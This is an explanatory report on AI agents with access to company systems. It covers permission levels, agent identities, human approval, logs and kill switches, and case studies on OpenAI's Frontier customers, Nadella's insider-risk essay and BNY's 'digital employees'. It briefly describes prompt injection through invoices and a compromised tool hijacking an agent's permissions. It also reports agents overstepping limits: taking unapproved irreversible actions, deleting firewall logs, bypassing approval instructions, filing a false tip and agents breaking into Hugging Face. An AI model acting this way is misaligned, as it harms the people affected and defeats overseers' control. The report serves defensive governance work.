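# AI agents with access to company systems: which firms have granted it, how they oversee it, and how newsrooms and archives compare

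## What it means to give an AI agent access to company systems

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses its own steps and uses software tools to finish a task. Giving it system access means letting it read from or act on a company's internal software and data, and companies vary widely in how much access they grant. Since 2025, large companies have let agents log in to payment records, customer databases and code, and in some cases change them. Most of the well-documented cases come from banking and technology. Newsrooms and archives have a reputation for more caution.

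A chatbot takes a question and returns text. If asked why a supplier's invoice is still unpaid, it can list the usual causes or write a polite letter. An agent with a login to the accounts system can look up the invoice, match it to the purchase order and, if its permissions allow, pay it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), that there is no consensus on exactly where the line between the two lies, but that agents usually plan, decide and act over several steps toward a goal that a user sets.

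What an agent can do in a company's systems depends mostly on its tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public agent tools into those that read data, those that analyze it and those that change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Tools that change things rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, 90% of which were for software development, so the shift may look quite different in a bank's accounts department.

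An AI agent can carry out a bad idea that a chatbot could only suggest. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, drew attention to an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not undo.

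### Logins, connectors and MCP

A language model can open a database only through another program. The model produces a request that names a tool and supplies the inputs, the program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. This loop may run many times in one task.

An agent can get into a company's software through a connector, a piece of code that offers a fixed set of functions in one system, such as "find invoice" or "create payment". It can also use a computer as a person would, by clicking and typing in a browser. IMDA notes that this greatly widens what an agent can reach, because nobody has to build the functions first. Either way, the company's software will normally require a login.

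The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, introduced by Anthropic in 2024, for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Connecting ten AI products to twenty business systems could otherwise take 200 separate connectors, but each product and system has to support MCP only once. The company or its software supplier runs an "MCP server", a small program through which AI products can use a system's functions as tools. For permissions, MCP relies on OAuth, an established standard that lets one program give another limited access through a token, without sharing a password.

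Adoption has been fast by Anthropic's count. Its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits and lists over 950 servers in the directory for Claude, its AI model. Downloads are a poor measure of how many companies have connected sensitive systems. An administrator can now authorize a connector once, and every employee in the right group gets it at first login. This saves a lot of work, but it also means one person's decision can open a system to the agents of thousands of colleagues. Companies can also apply controls at the MCP layer, where IMDA suggests they filter sensitive data and log every request.

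### Four levels of authority

A hypothetical wholesaler receives 2,000 supplier invoices a day and uses an AI agent to help handle them. Read access would let the agent only look things up, while write access would let it change records, send messages or run transactions.

| Level | What the invoice agent does | Access to the payment system | Who sends the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads | Finds invoices and orders, answers a clerk's questions | Read | The clerk |
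| 2. Drafts | Also fills in a proposed payment | Read | The clerk, after checking the draft |
| 3. Acts after approval | Prepares the payment and waits | Write | The agent, once the clerk agrees |
| 4. Acts alone | Pays | Write | The agent |

Reading is the safest level, but it still carries risk. Invoices come from outsiders, who can hide instructions in them, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent at level 1 cannot pay a fraudster, but hidden instructions could distort its answers, or make it reveal company data if it has any way to send it out.

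Levels 2 and 3 look almost the same to the clerk, who in both cases reads a proposal and clicks. The difference appears when the approval step fails. At level 2 the agent has no permission to pay, so no money moves. At level 3 it does have permission, so only the approval step prevents an unapproved payment. Instructing the model to "always ask first" is a weak safeguard, since the agent may bypass or lose track of the instruction, and IMDA recommends that companies enforce approval in the surrounding system where they can. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) raises a related concern about checks inside the agent's own program, which the same team changes along with the agent, in the same release and under the same pressure.

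Companies also mean different things by approval. IMDA's framework describes four degrees of human involvement, ranging from a person approving every action to a person only observing. In between, the agent may need consent for any payment, or only for payments above a set amount. A company could truthfully claim "human approval" for its invoice agent whether a clerk approves every invoice or only those above $50,000.

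One agent can work at several levels at once. Dayos, a business software company whose account appears in IMDA's framework, sorts its internal IT requests by risk. For about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The Singaporean bank OCBC stays at level 2 in its example. Its agents draft a memo on the source of a private client's wealth, and designated staff validate it. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking by default but needs approval to edit them. One approval can cover many actions, since approval to edit lasts until the end of the session and approval for a shell command can be permanent within a project.

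### Whose login the agent uses

If the wholesaler finds that it has paid an invoice twice, whether anyone can work out what happened depends largely on the login used to make the payment.

The quickest arrangement is to let the agent use the clerk's login. It then has all the clerk's permissions, including those unrelated to invoices. Its actions are also, in the words of *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, "indistinguishable, in every downstream log" from the clerk's, so either may be blamed for the other's mistakes.

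A shared service account is a login for software that isn't tied to a particular person. If an agent uses one, the clerk isn't blamed for its actions, but the account doesn't identify who is responsible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists such accounts among the reasons a company can know which agent was at fault and still find no accountable person. The accounts also tend to be neglected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes credentials that developers create, leave in configuration files and never review. That was tolerable for a program that did the same thing every night, but it is riskier for an agent, which chooses its actions from inputs its developer never saw.

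The third option is to give the agent its own login, called an agent identity, so that its actions can be told apart from a person's. The payment log then identifies the invoice agent, and a register lists its owner. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint publication with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends that developers build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own cryptographic keys. IMDA adds that the record should show whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user.

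Sources disagree about how ready the technology is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* holds that mature standards can already close these gaps. IMDA is less confident because current login systems are mostly designed for one individual with fixed permissions and work poorly when an agent serves several people or creates sub-agents. Both can be right, since a single invoice agent inside one company is an easier case. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US standards body NIST were still asking, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how to tie an agent's logged action back to a person's authorization. Galluzzo (2026) reported in a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, that their draft drew over 600 formal responses.

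Giving an agent an identity does little good if its permissions are too wide. In one scenario from the five countries' joint guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions were carried out under a trusted identity.

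The standard defense is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. For the invoice agent, general permission to use the payment system is far too broad. A tighter grant would cover only payments to suppliers already on file, against a matching order and up to a fixed sum. Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software because nobody can list in advance every step an agent will need, and Booth and colleagues leave that as an open question too.

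### What a reviewer lets through

Human approval means that a person must agree before the agent's action takes effect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is required.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent gets 0.5% of the wholesaler's 2,000 daily invoices wrong, which is 10 a day. If a reviewer checks every invoice before payment and catches 80% of the errors, 2 wrong payments go out each day. If the reviewer checks a random one in ten and still catches 80% of the errors in that sample, which contains one on average, about 9.2 wrong payments go out each day. Over 250 working days, that comes to 500 wrong payments with full review and 2,300 with sampling.

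At a minute per invoice, checking every invoice takes 33 hours of work a day, or about four clerks, while checking one in ten takes a little over three hours. The sample also works reasonably well for detecting a sudden rise in errors. If a software update pushed the error rate to 5%, the sample would turn up about 8 errors on the first day, compared with one at most on a normal day. But if the company checks invoices after paying them, it can only try to recover the money lost to errors. Dayos relies on audits after the event only for actions it can reverse.

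The 80% is the weakest figure in this calculation, because people tire and come to trust a system that is nearly always right. IMDA suggests watching how often reviewers reject the agent's proposals, since a very low rate may mean that they approve without looking. This check works poorly when the agent is accurate. The careful reviewer above rejects only 8 invoices in 2,000. With 100 invoices a day, that reviewer would reject nothing on about two days in three, and on those days the rejection rate would be the same as that of a colleague who never reads them.

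### Logs and kill switches

An activity log records which systems an agent used, what it did and who approved it. The agent must not be able to change or delete this log. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent with broad write access that installs security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies advise isolating agents where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

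A kill switch immediately disconnects an agent from other systems. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organizations to have mechanisms that interrupt or halt agents. If the agent has its own identity, revoking one login can be enough. If it borrows the clerk's login, the company has to lock out the clerk too, and if it uses a shared account, every other program on that account also stops. An agent that pays 2,000 invoices over an eight-hour day would pay another 250 during an hour spent looking for the person with authority to stop it.

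### Six questions for every case

Six questions pin down what a company has granted:

1. Which systems can the agent reach?
2. Can it only read, or also write?
3. Whose identity does it use?
4. Who approves its actions, and which ones?
5. What does the activity log record?
6. Who can stop it, and how quickly?

They overlap heavily with the ten principles for managing agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Those principles include least privilege, traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. Public accounts rarely cover all six. In describing its wealth memo, OCBC identifies the documents the agents process and the people who approve the result, but does not explain how the agents log in or who can shut them down.

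### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from one of three kinds of evidence, and the most detailed is usually a firm's own statement, such as the OCBC and Tencent accounts in IMDA's framework. The firm knows its systems, and a bank in particular has reason not to mislead its regulator. But the firm also chooses the example and what to leave out, and a government may publish the account without anyone having inspected the system. Some firms also have a product to sell. Dayos built the platform it describes using, so its reported saving of $121,000 a year in license fees is also advertising for that platform.

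Suppliers' customer lists name many more firms but give much less detail about each. Such lists are common among sellers of agent platforms, which are products for building, connecting and managing many agents across a company's software. A logo on a web page may represent an adopter, which is a firm said to be using the product in its work, or a pilot, which is a firm said only to be testing it. Quotations can also be misread. Anthropic's MCP announcement quotes Intuit and Zoom, but neither statement describes what an agent may do inside the firm. Intuit's expresses general support for the standard, and Zoom's concerns servers that carry meeting content into other companies' AI products.

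Press reports from unnamed sources can reveal what a firm would rather keep quiet, especially failures. Readers cannot judge how close the source was to the events or whether they hold a grudge, so a firm's confirmation or denial matters a lot, as does a second report from separate sources. A repeated report is easy to mistake for a confirmed one, whether or not the original named its sources. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate's notice about the gym bookings relays an ABC News story, so the two count as one source.

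## OpenAI's Frontier and rival agent platforms: the companies named as customers

OpenAI launched its agent platform, Frontier, on February 5, 2026. In its launch post, OpenAI (2026) named HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber among the first companies to adopt it, and said that dozens of existing customers, including Cisco, T-Mobile and the Spanish bank BBVA, had already piloted "Frontier's approach". Between them, these companies hold insurance claims, bank loans, tax records and phone accounts, so it matters what an agent at each one can reach, but the list includes very little information about that.

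### The parts of Frontier

OpenAI based Frontier on how companies bring in new staff, who get training, access to the right systems, feedback and limits. It argues that agents, which it calls "AI coworkers", need the same. The agents can be the customer's own, OpenAI's or another supplier's. Employees work with them in ChatGPT, OpenAI's Atlas browser or the software they already use.

One part of Frontier, Business Context, connects a company's data warehouses (large databases used for analysis), customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications. If a customer complains about a late refund, the complaint may be in the ticketing tool, the order in a sales database and the refund rule in an internal handbook, and the customer may have a different number in each system. An agent with three separate connectors would have to work out how the information fits together. OpenAI wants Frontier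 to hold the connections and their meanings in one place, a "semantic layer" that every agent can consult.

Joining the systems is convenient, but it also makes a badly set permission more serious. An agent built for marketing might be able to read complaints unless someone has blocked it. OpenAI promised explicit permissions for each agent but published little about how the shared layer enforces them. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises*, support for MCP was the only specific product detail available at launch about security and links to existing systems.

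Frontier provides an execution environment where agents can handle files, run code and use tools. It can run on the customer's own machines, in the customer's cloud or on OpenAI's servers, and the choice affects where company data goes. Agents also build up "memories" of earlier work, which OpenAI says improve their performance. These memories complicate oversight, because an agent that passed a test in March may be drawing on different information by June, even if nobody has changed its instructions or permissions.

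OpenAI's models have since come to depend less on connectors. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person would, so developers need not build a dedicated link to each one. A connector that offers only "find invoice" also prevents the agent from doing anything else through it. An agent working at a screen can press any button its login allows, so only the login's permissions limit what it can do.

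Frontier's evaluation tools score what agents produce, so that managers can see what works and the agents can improve. OpenAI gave few specifics, but *Management for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, inferred from the promotional pictures that customers can score an agent against known correct answers or have another language model judge a quality such as politeness. Scoring finished work can show that an agent gets one refund in fifty wrong, but preventing a wrong refund requires an approval step or a tighter permission.

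Each Frontier agent has its own identity. As of November 2026, OpenAI says on its product page that customers can limit an agent's access to what each task requires (least privilege), and that the same access management covers employees and agents. It also offers detailed logs of what agents do. Frontier therefore answers two of the six questions that define an agent's access: whose identity it uses and what the log records. Each customer decides which systems the agent can reach and whether it can write to them. The other two questions are who approves the agent's actions and who can stop it. Neither the launch post nor the product page describes a step where a person approves an action before it takes effect, or a control that halts an agent partway through a task. Frontier may well have both, but it is odd to omit them because OpenAI recommends the product for "sensitive and regulated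 environments".

OpenAI also cites security standards such as SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001. These mostly concern how a supplier runs its own service, so a supplier could meet them all even if a customer gave its procurement agent unrestricted access to the finance system.

### Engineers on the customer's premises

OpenAI also places "forward deployed engineers" inside Frontier customers to help build and run the agents and to pass what they learn back to OpenAI's researchers. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechTarget that Frontier was not yet a generally available package at launch, and that the engineers would probably have to do custom work to connect it to each customer's systems.

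Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's program, says a team usually has one to five engineers and stays for months to years. Zhao's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”* relays his account in Chinese from a Wall Street Journal report. ITPro's *OpenAI ramps up enterprise AI push with new consultancy launch* quotes Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, who described the work to CNBC as sitting with users, understanding a workflow and connecting back-office applications to the model.

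This help probably produces better agents, since most companies have never built one, but the people who know an agent best may then work for its supplier. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* warned about checks that the agent's own developers control, and the same concern applies here unless the customer's security staff control the permissions. OpenAI did not specify in its launch post what access the engineers get.

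### Adopters, pilots and nine names

The launch coverage blurred the difference between adopting Frontier and piloting it. Axios, which disclosed a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* that dozens of companies had "already adopted" Frontier. OpenAI itself had claimed dozens of pilots of Frontier's "approach", which could mean earlier projects with other OpenAI tools.

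OpenAI's launch post names Intuit, Thermo Fisher, Uber, Cisco and T-Mobile but gives no detail about their systems or controls, though those firms may have disclosed more elsewhere. Executives at the other four companies have described their plans or work themselves. Joe Park, State Farm's chief digital information officer, published a statement on launch day (Park (2026), in *State Farm® Advances AI Vision Through Collaboration with OpenAI*), and HP (2026) issued a press release in June. Help Net Security's *OpenAI Frontier organizes AI agents under one system* (2026) quotes Greg Pavlik, an executive vice president at Oracle. The report that Zhao relays quotes Fran Martínez López, BBVA's head of risk transformation.

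| Company | OpenAI's label at launch | Systems reached | Controls in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP | Adopter | HP lists planned areas: customer and partner service, device data, employee productivity, software development | HP and OpenAI still had to work these out in June |
| Intuit | Adopter | No detail in OpenAI's launch post | No detail in OpenAI's launch post |
| Oracle | Adopter | No detail in Pavlik's quotation | No detail in Pavlik's quotation |
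| State Farm | Adopter | No detail in Park's statement | Park promises "rigorous security and oversight", without specifics |
| Thermo Fisher | Adopter | No detail in OpenAI's launch post | No detail in OpenAI's launch post |
| Uber | Adopter | No detail in OpenAI's launch post | No detail in OpenAI's launch post |
| BBVA | Pilot | López describes a credit-risk tool, without tying it to Frontier | Agents that check other agents' output |
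| Cisco | Pilot | No detail in OpenAI's launch post | No detail in OpenAI's launch post |
| T-Mobile | Pilot | No detail in OpenAI's launch post | No detail in OpenAI's launch post |

BBVA's checking agents are the only control in the table that a customer says is in place. The separate identities, scoped permissions and logs are features that OpenAI offers. A Frontier customer might use all of them or might give one agent an administrator's permissions, and outsiders could not tell which from the list of customers.

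Pavlik's quotation is particularly hard to interpret because he works for the part of Oracle that sells cloud computing to other companies, and TechTarget counts Oracle among Frontier's competitors. When he called Frontier "a strong platform" for introducing AI uses "that work across the business", he may have had Oracle's clients in mind as much as its own accounts department.

### State Farm: "just beginning to explore"

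State Farm is the largest provider of car and home insurance in the United States, with more than 96 million policies and accounts. OpenAI listed it as an adopter. The same day, Park wrote that the insurer was "just beginning to explore this relationship" and planned to introduce capabilities over time, which sounds like a pilot or the stage before one. He attached a note saying that AI agents are tools that "work with human supervision" and should not be confused with licensed insurance agents.

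In a LinkedIn post quoted that month by the trade publication Carrier Management (2026), Park imagined an insurance agent using Frontier to get "the right answers in seconds instead of minutes" while helping a customer. This use is level 1 on the scale of authority because the software only looks things up.

By May, State Farm was rolling out Navi, an assistant that finds price quotes and policy details inside the software its insurance agents use, Carrier Management (2026) reported. Another tool, Household Story, summarizes a household's concerns and recommends products, and State Farm was piloting a virtual assistant that gathers information when a customer first reports a loss. These tools must draw on policy or customer records of some kind. But the report does not link any of them to Frontier, and State Farm was also working with other technology companies that it did not name, so Navi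 is not proof that Frontier has access to State Farm's policy records.

Two of State Farm's competitors have been more specific about what their AI systems do. In February, Travelers launched an assistant that talks by phone to customers reporting car damage. According to Carrier Management, it gives callers information about their policies and guides them through submitting a claim, and they can ask for a person at any point. Travelers built it with OpenAI's models and voice interface, and its announcement was about those, not Frontier. Allstate's chief executive, Tom Wilson, told investors that AI was selling one product directly to customers in three states. "It's closing policies," he said, without naming the product or the supplier. Both companies describe software that takes part in transactions, which goes well beyond what Park described, but neither is on Frontier's list.

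### HP: from adopter to deployment in five months

OpenAI listed HP among Frontier's first adopters in February 2026, but HP did not announce that it would deploy the platform until June 28. HP calls the period that began in February "exploratory" and used it to run pilots assessing Frontier's technical abilities, its security and how well it would connect to HP's systems. When HP announced the deployment, the specific uses still had to be refined. HP and OpenAI planned to develop them jointly to meet HP's standards for data integration, governance and security.

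On the same day OpenAI (2026) published a much more detailed version. It said that one HP engineer had worked through 122 pull requests (proposed changes to code) across 43 projects within weeks, and that a security team had fixed several bugs in a day, which the team estimated could have taken up to a month. OpenAI credits these results to its models, and elsewhere to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. The results are therefore evidence that HP's staff found OpenAI's tools useful, but not that Frontier's agents were working in HP's systems. OpenAI also reports that the security team freed up about 82 hours a week, which it calls a "directional estimate".

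OpenAI's account of Frontier at HP mostly describes future uses. Agents would guide HP's resellers, more than 100,000 of which use its partner portal, and help customers complete routine tasks. HP was also exploring whether agents could investigate crashes and Wi-Fi faults using data from the Workforce Experience Platform, its system for managing fleets of computers and printers. OpenAI expects this eventually to support repairs. Investigating a fault needs only read access, but repairing one would normally need permission to change something on a machine. Many of those machines belong to HP's customers, so an agent's error could affect systems well outside HP.

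OpenAI also says that HP is using Frontier to understand which agents are running, what information each can use and how their actions are governed. If so, HP has a central register of its agents, which many firms lack. In its own release, however, HP describes a layer that it is still building.

### BBVA: 80% accuracy, and agents that check agents

BBVA's account is the most informative about how an agent works. The bank's risk team had worked alone for months on an AI application for analyzing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer then proposed a different design, with a set of agents that only evaluated the others' output. According to Zhao, accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%.

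The error rate therefore fell by more than half, from over 40% to 20%. That is still high for lending, though how much it matters depends on what BBVA counts as an error, which the report does not define. An error could be a missing footnote in a memo or a bad borrower rated as safe. At this level of accuracy, the tool could reasonably assist a credit analyst but would be a poor replacement for one. It is also unclear whether an analyst reviews every result.

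The checking agents are a real control, but they differ from human approval. They can check every case without getting tired, but may miss the same things as the agents they check if both run on the same model. The report does not identify the model behind either group.

BBVA also has an interest in the project's success. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook* reported that the bank is one of the investors and partners in the company OpenAI set up in May to place its engineers with customers. OpenAI uses BBVA as a reference, saying their work together began with ChatGPT Enterprise and has since grown to 120,000 employees in 25 countries. That figure measures how many staff have the tools, not what agents can do in BBVA's systems.

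### The customers without names

OpenAI did not name the companies behind the most impressive results in its Frontier launch post. It described a manufacturer that cut production planning from six weeks to a day, and an energy producer whose output rose by up to 5%, worth more than $1 billion in revenue. Outsiders cannot check these results. OpenAI presented them as examples of its earlier work with businesses, so they predate Frontier.

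OpenAI does describe the agents' access in one case, without naming the company. Engineers at a company that tests hardware were spending nearly half their time tracing the causes of failed tests. Agents now gather the simulation logs, internal documents and code, identify the most likely cause and propose what to do next. OpenAI says this takes a few minutes, compared with about four hours before. As described, the agents don't change anything, so a wrong diagnosis would waste an engineer's time without damaging the product.

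OpenAI's marketing describes a more ambitious use. Its standard example, given in *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), is an agent that resolves a customer's problem by consulting the customer records, checking the policies and filing the update, "escalating only when needed". That agent has write access and mostly acts alone, which puts it at level 4. None of the four companies with executives on record describes a Frontier agent of this kind in the statements above.

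### What has happened to Frontier since launch

OpenAI has expanded Frontier mainly by adding people who can install it. On February 23 it signed multi-year partnerships with the consulting firms BCG, McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini. At that point only a limited set of customers had access, and OpenAI promised wider availability over the following few months.

In May, OpenAI set up the OpenAI Deployment Company, a subsidiary it controls, with more than $4 billion from investors led by the private equity firm TPG. The Decoder counts 19 investors, consultants and integrators, including Goldman Sachs. The subsidiary first acquired Tomoro, a British consultancy with about 150 engineers and specialists. Zhao reports that a later acquisition, Northslope, brought the number of engineers placed with customers into the hundreds. By November, OpenAI's product page listed an "Enterprise Frontier Program"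 staffed by the Deployment Company. Engineers still worked alongside the customer's own team, as in the February sales model.

OpenAI also opened other ways to run agents on its models. In April, a day after OpenAI and Microsoft ended Microsoft's exclusive right to distribute those models, Amazon's cloud division AWS introduced Bedrock Managed Agents in limited preview. Each agent has its own identity, logs every action and runs inside the customer's own environment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*. OpenAI (2026) announced on December 1 that Bedrock Managed Agents was in public preview. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes a managed service for developers, released in September, that keeps agents running for days and gives them a place to work with files and run code.

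These routes overlap, and a company can use OpenAI's agents without using Frontier. Travelers' claims assistant and HP's use of Codex are examples. On a customer list, "works with OpenAI" is therefore an even weaker clue than "adopted Frontier".

### Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and Anthropic

Frontier entered a crowded market. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Frontier, aims to be AI agent orchestrator* called it "yet another agent builder and control tower tool" taken by itself, and observed that most such products sound the same. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, argued that a single platform would spare companies the trouble she had at the grocery delivery firm Instacart, where her teams spent months integrating incompatible tools. Several of OpenAI's rivals make the same promise, so a large firm could still end up using more than one platform.

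Frontier differs from its rivals mainly in that its agents work across many suppliers' systems. Salesforce builds its Agentforce agents into its own customer-records software, and Microsoft builds Copilot agents into its office programs, as Goldman (2026) explains in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*. With an embedded agent, the customer starts with one set of data and one supplier's permissions to configure. A Frontier agent can follow a problem from the sales records to the warehouse, but the customer has to grant and review access in each system.

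Microsoft released its own product for overseeing agents, Agent 365, a few months before Frontier. *Management for Agents* finds Agent 365 more focused on security and governance than Frontier, which has more features for building and improving agents. Google's counterpart is Gemini Enterprise. Constellation Research thought the big cloud companies, including Google, had an advantage because they "simply look more neutral" than OpenAI.

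Anthropic entered the market with a tool for individual employees. Claude Cowork, released in January 2026, lets its Claude model act across common business software, and Anthropic soon added plugins for fields such as law and marketing. Cowork and OpenClaw, a separate desktop agent, were both subjects of prominent security reports in the weeks before Frontier's launch. Torsten Volk, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that such tools can "wreak a ton of havoc" in a large company, and he saw an opening for Frontier to bring them under control. The concern is reasonable, since an agent that one employee sets up on a laptop may never appear in the company's register of agents.

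Large customers that have confirmed which internal systems these products reach are harder to find in this coverage. Neither Goldman nor Constellation Research names a customer of the four rivals when comparing them with Frontier, though both were writing about OpenAI and had little reason to. Carrier Management mentions a partnership that gave 10,000 Travelers employees AI assistants from Anthropic, but doesn't list the systems involved. The four companies' customers may have confirmed access elsewhere, and a missing name in launch coverage is no evidence that an agent lacks access.

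### Nadella's case for treating models as insider risks

On October 10, 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay on X titled "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era". ("Super Intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI.) An insider risk is the danger from people who have legitimate access, such as an employee who steals data or whose password a criminal has stolen. Nadella argued that companies should think about AI models in the same way.

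He wrote that engineers can usually trace a conventional program's misbehavior to particular lines of code, but nobody can reliably trace a model's behavior to particular training data or to the numbers inside it. Financial Express' *'Insider risks'* quotes him as saying that companies nonetheless give these systems access to "our most sensitive data" and let them take critical actions. He concluded that a supplier's assurances are not enough, and that a company needs controls that work even if the model doesn't behave as promised. This applies even if models aren't malicious, he wrote, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised.

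Nadella summed up the remedy as separating "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains that a model might recommend a transaction without the power to approve or execute it. This is level 2 in the invoice example.

The essay sets out seven principles, listed in NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026). Several restate rules that the Australian Signals Directorate and IMDA had already recommended, including records the agent cannot alter and permissions it cannot change. Others go further. No model should verify its own work, so a separate model or an independent mechanism should help check any high-impact recommendation. Companies should test the whole system for attacks and unusual situations as well as for success at ordinary tasks. When an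 AI system fails or is compromised, they should promptly tell affected parties and share details of which safeguards failed. They should also assume from the start that a model is compromised, and have an "emergency brake" that lets an authorized person stop it mid-task.

Recent events gave the argument some support. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed a series of incidents in which their models acted in unintended ways, including a false tip that an Anthropic model submitted in a homicide case and several hacks of other organizations' websites, according to NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI called that a "warning shot". Some of the incidents happened during the developers' own tests, which are harsher than routine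 work such as processing invoices. They are therefore better evidence that models can get around limits than of how often a company's invoice agent will do so.

Nadella also had commercial reasons to make the case. Microsoft sells AI models from its cloud and tools for governing agents, and it could sell both to a customer persuaded that it needs several models and a separate layer of control. Early support also came from within the industry, from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and Aaron Levie, who runs Box, which sells software for storing company documents. None of this makes the argument wrong, and much of it is ordinary security practice. Banks, for example, have long stopped one employee from both creating and approving a payment.

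Companies control human insiders partly through the threat of dismissal or prosecution. That threat has little effect on a model, so companies have to rely more on technical limits. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake in many departments at once, so Nadella's advice to use more than one model is sensible, though different models can share blind spots. An emergency brake can't recover money that has already left the account.

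OpenAI compares an agent to a new hire who becomes more useful with context, memory and feedback, while Nadella compares it to an insider who may already be compromised. The difference matters when a Frontier customer uses OpenAI's model, evaluation tools, logs and engineers, because OpenAI then supplies both the agent and most of the evidence about it. Frontier also accepts agents from other suppliers and can run in the customer's own cloud, so a customer could divide the work differently. Under Nadella's principles, the customer would hold the permissions and logs and have someone other than OpenAI check the agent's work.

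## BNY's "digital employees"

The Bank of New York Mellon, now called BNY, built its own agent platform instead of buying one like Frontier, which makes it easier for the bank to control its agents' permissions and logs itself. BNY's main business is looking after other institutions' assets and moving their money. It holds $59.4 trillion for clients and handles $2.5 trillion in transactions a day, according to a May 2026 case study by Microsoft, one of its technology suppliers. Since 2025 BNY has given some of its AI agents their own company logins, email addresses and human managers. It calls them "digital employees". The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, rejects the comparison with employees.

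### Eliza, the platform underneath

*Banking on AI* (Schwartz, 2025) dates the project to early 2023, when BNY's senior executives met to decide how to adopt the technology behind ChatGPT. The bank set up a central AI Hub, which had around 100 staff according to WatersTechnology's *BNY doubles down on AI investments amid operating model overhaul*. The same year, it launched a platform called Eliza, named after Elizabeth Schuyler Hamilton, the wife of BNY's founder, Alexander Hamilton.

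Eliza gives employees a choice of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and lets them build assistants with those models. In *AI In the Next Phase* (2025), BNY says it wanted a platform that fitted its own data, risk and legal rules, could take on better models as they appeared, and would save it from paying for several similar tools. The bank still depends on suppliers. Eliza runs partly on Microsoft's cloud, and the email, shared documents and customer records it draws on are also in Microsoft products.

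The early assistants mostly gave advice. Fortune's *How BNY's new AI tool Eliza is minting an army* (2024) describes one that the head of BNY's clearance business was training to help his staff adopt Agile, a way of organizing software projects, so the bank would not have to pay consultants.

After BNY pushed employees to use Eliza, its in-house AI platform, adoption rose from 36% of employees in 2024 to 96% in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *BNY Says 96% of Employees Use In-House AI Platform*. Staff must complete training before they can use Eliza. By December 2025, 20,000 employees were building agents, according to OpenAI's (2025) customer story about the bank. At first they could build agents only for themselves. BNY later allowed certain teams and roles to share an agent with up to ten colleagues, which limits how many people a badly built agent can affect.

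These homemade agents are separate from the digital employees. As a personal assistant, Eliza can have wide access to an employee's information. Robin Vince, BNY's chief executive, said in Axios' *AI in the C-suite* (2026) that Eliza draws on his calendar, emails and documents to coach him each morning. The bank has also connected it to employees' feedback on one another. If colleagues complain that someone answers emails slowly, Eliza emphasizes that more in the person's daily coaching. BNY has not described any digital employee with access to such personal information.

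### A login, an email address and a manager

A digital employee is usually several agents combined to do one job. BNY gives it a login and an email address so that it can "essentially operate as a human would inside the environment", as Vince put it in Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). Each one also has an avatar, a number in the corporate directory and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output.

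When BNY described its agents to the Wall Street Journal in June 2025, they could already sign in to the same applications as their human colleagues. BNY planned to give them email and possibly access to Microsoft Teams. Bousquette (2025), in *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking*, reports that BNY wanted the agents to be able to contact their managers about problems they could not solve. By October they had email addresses.

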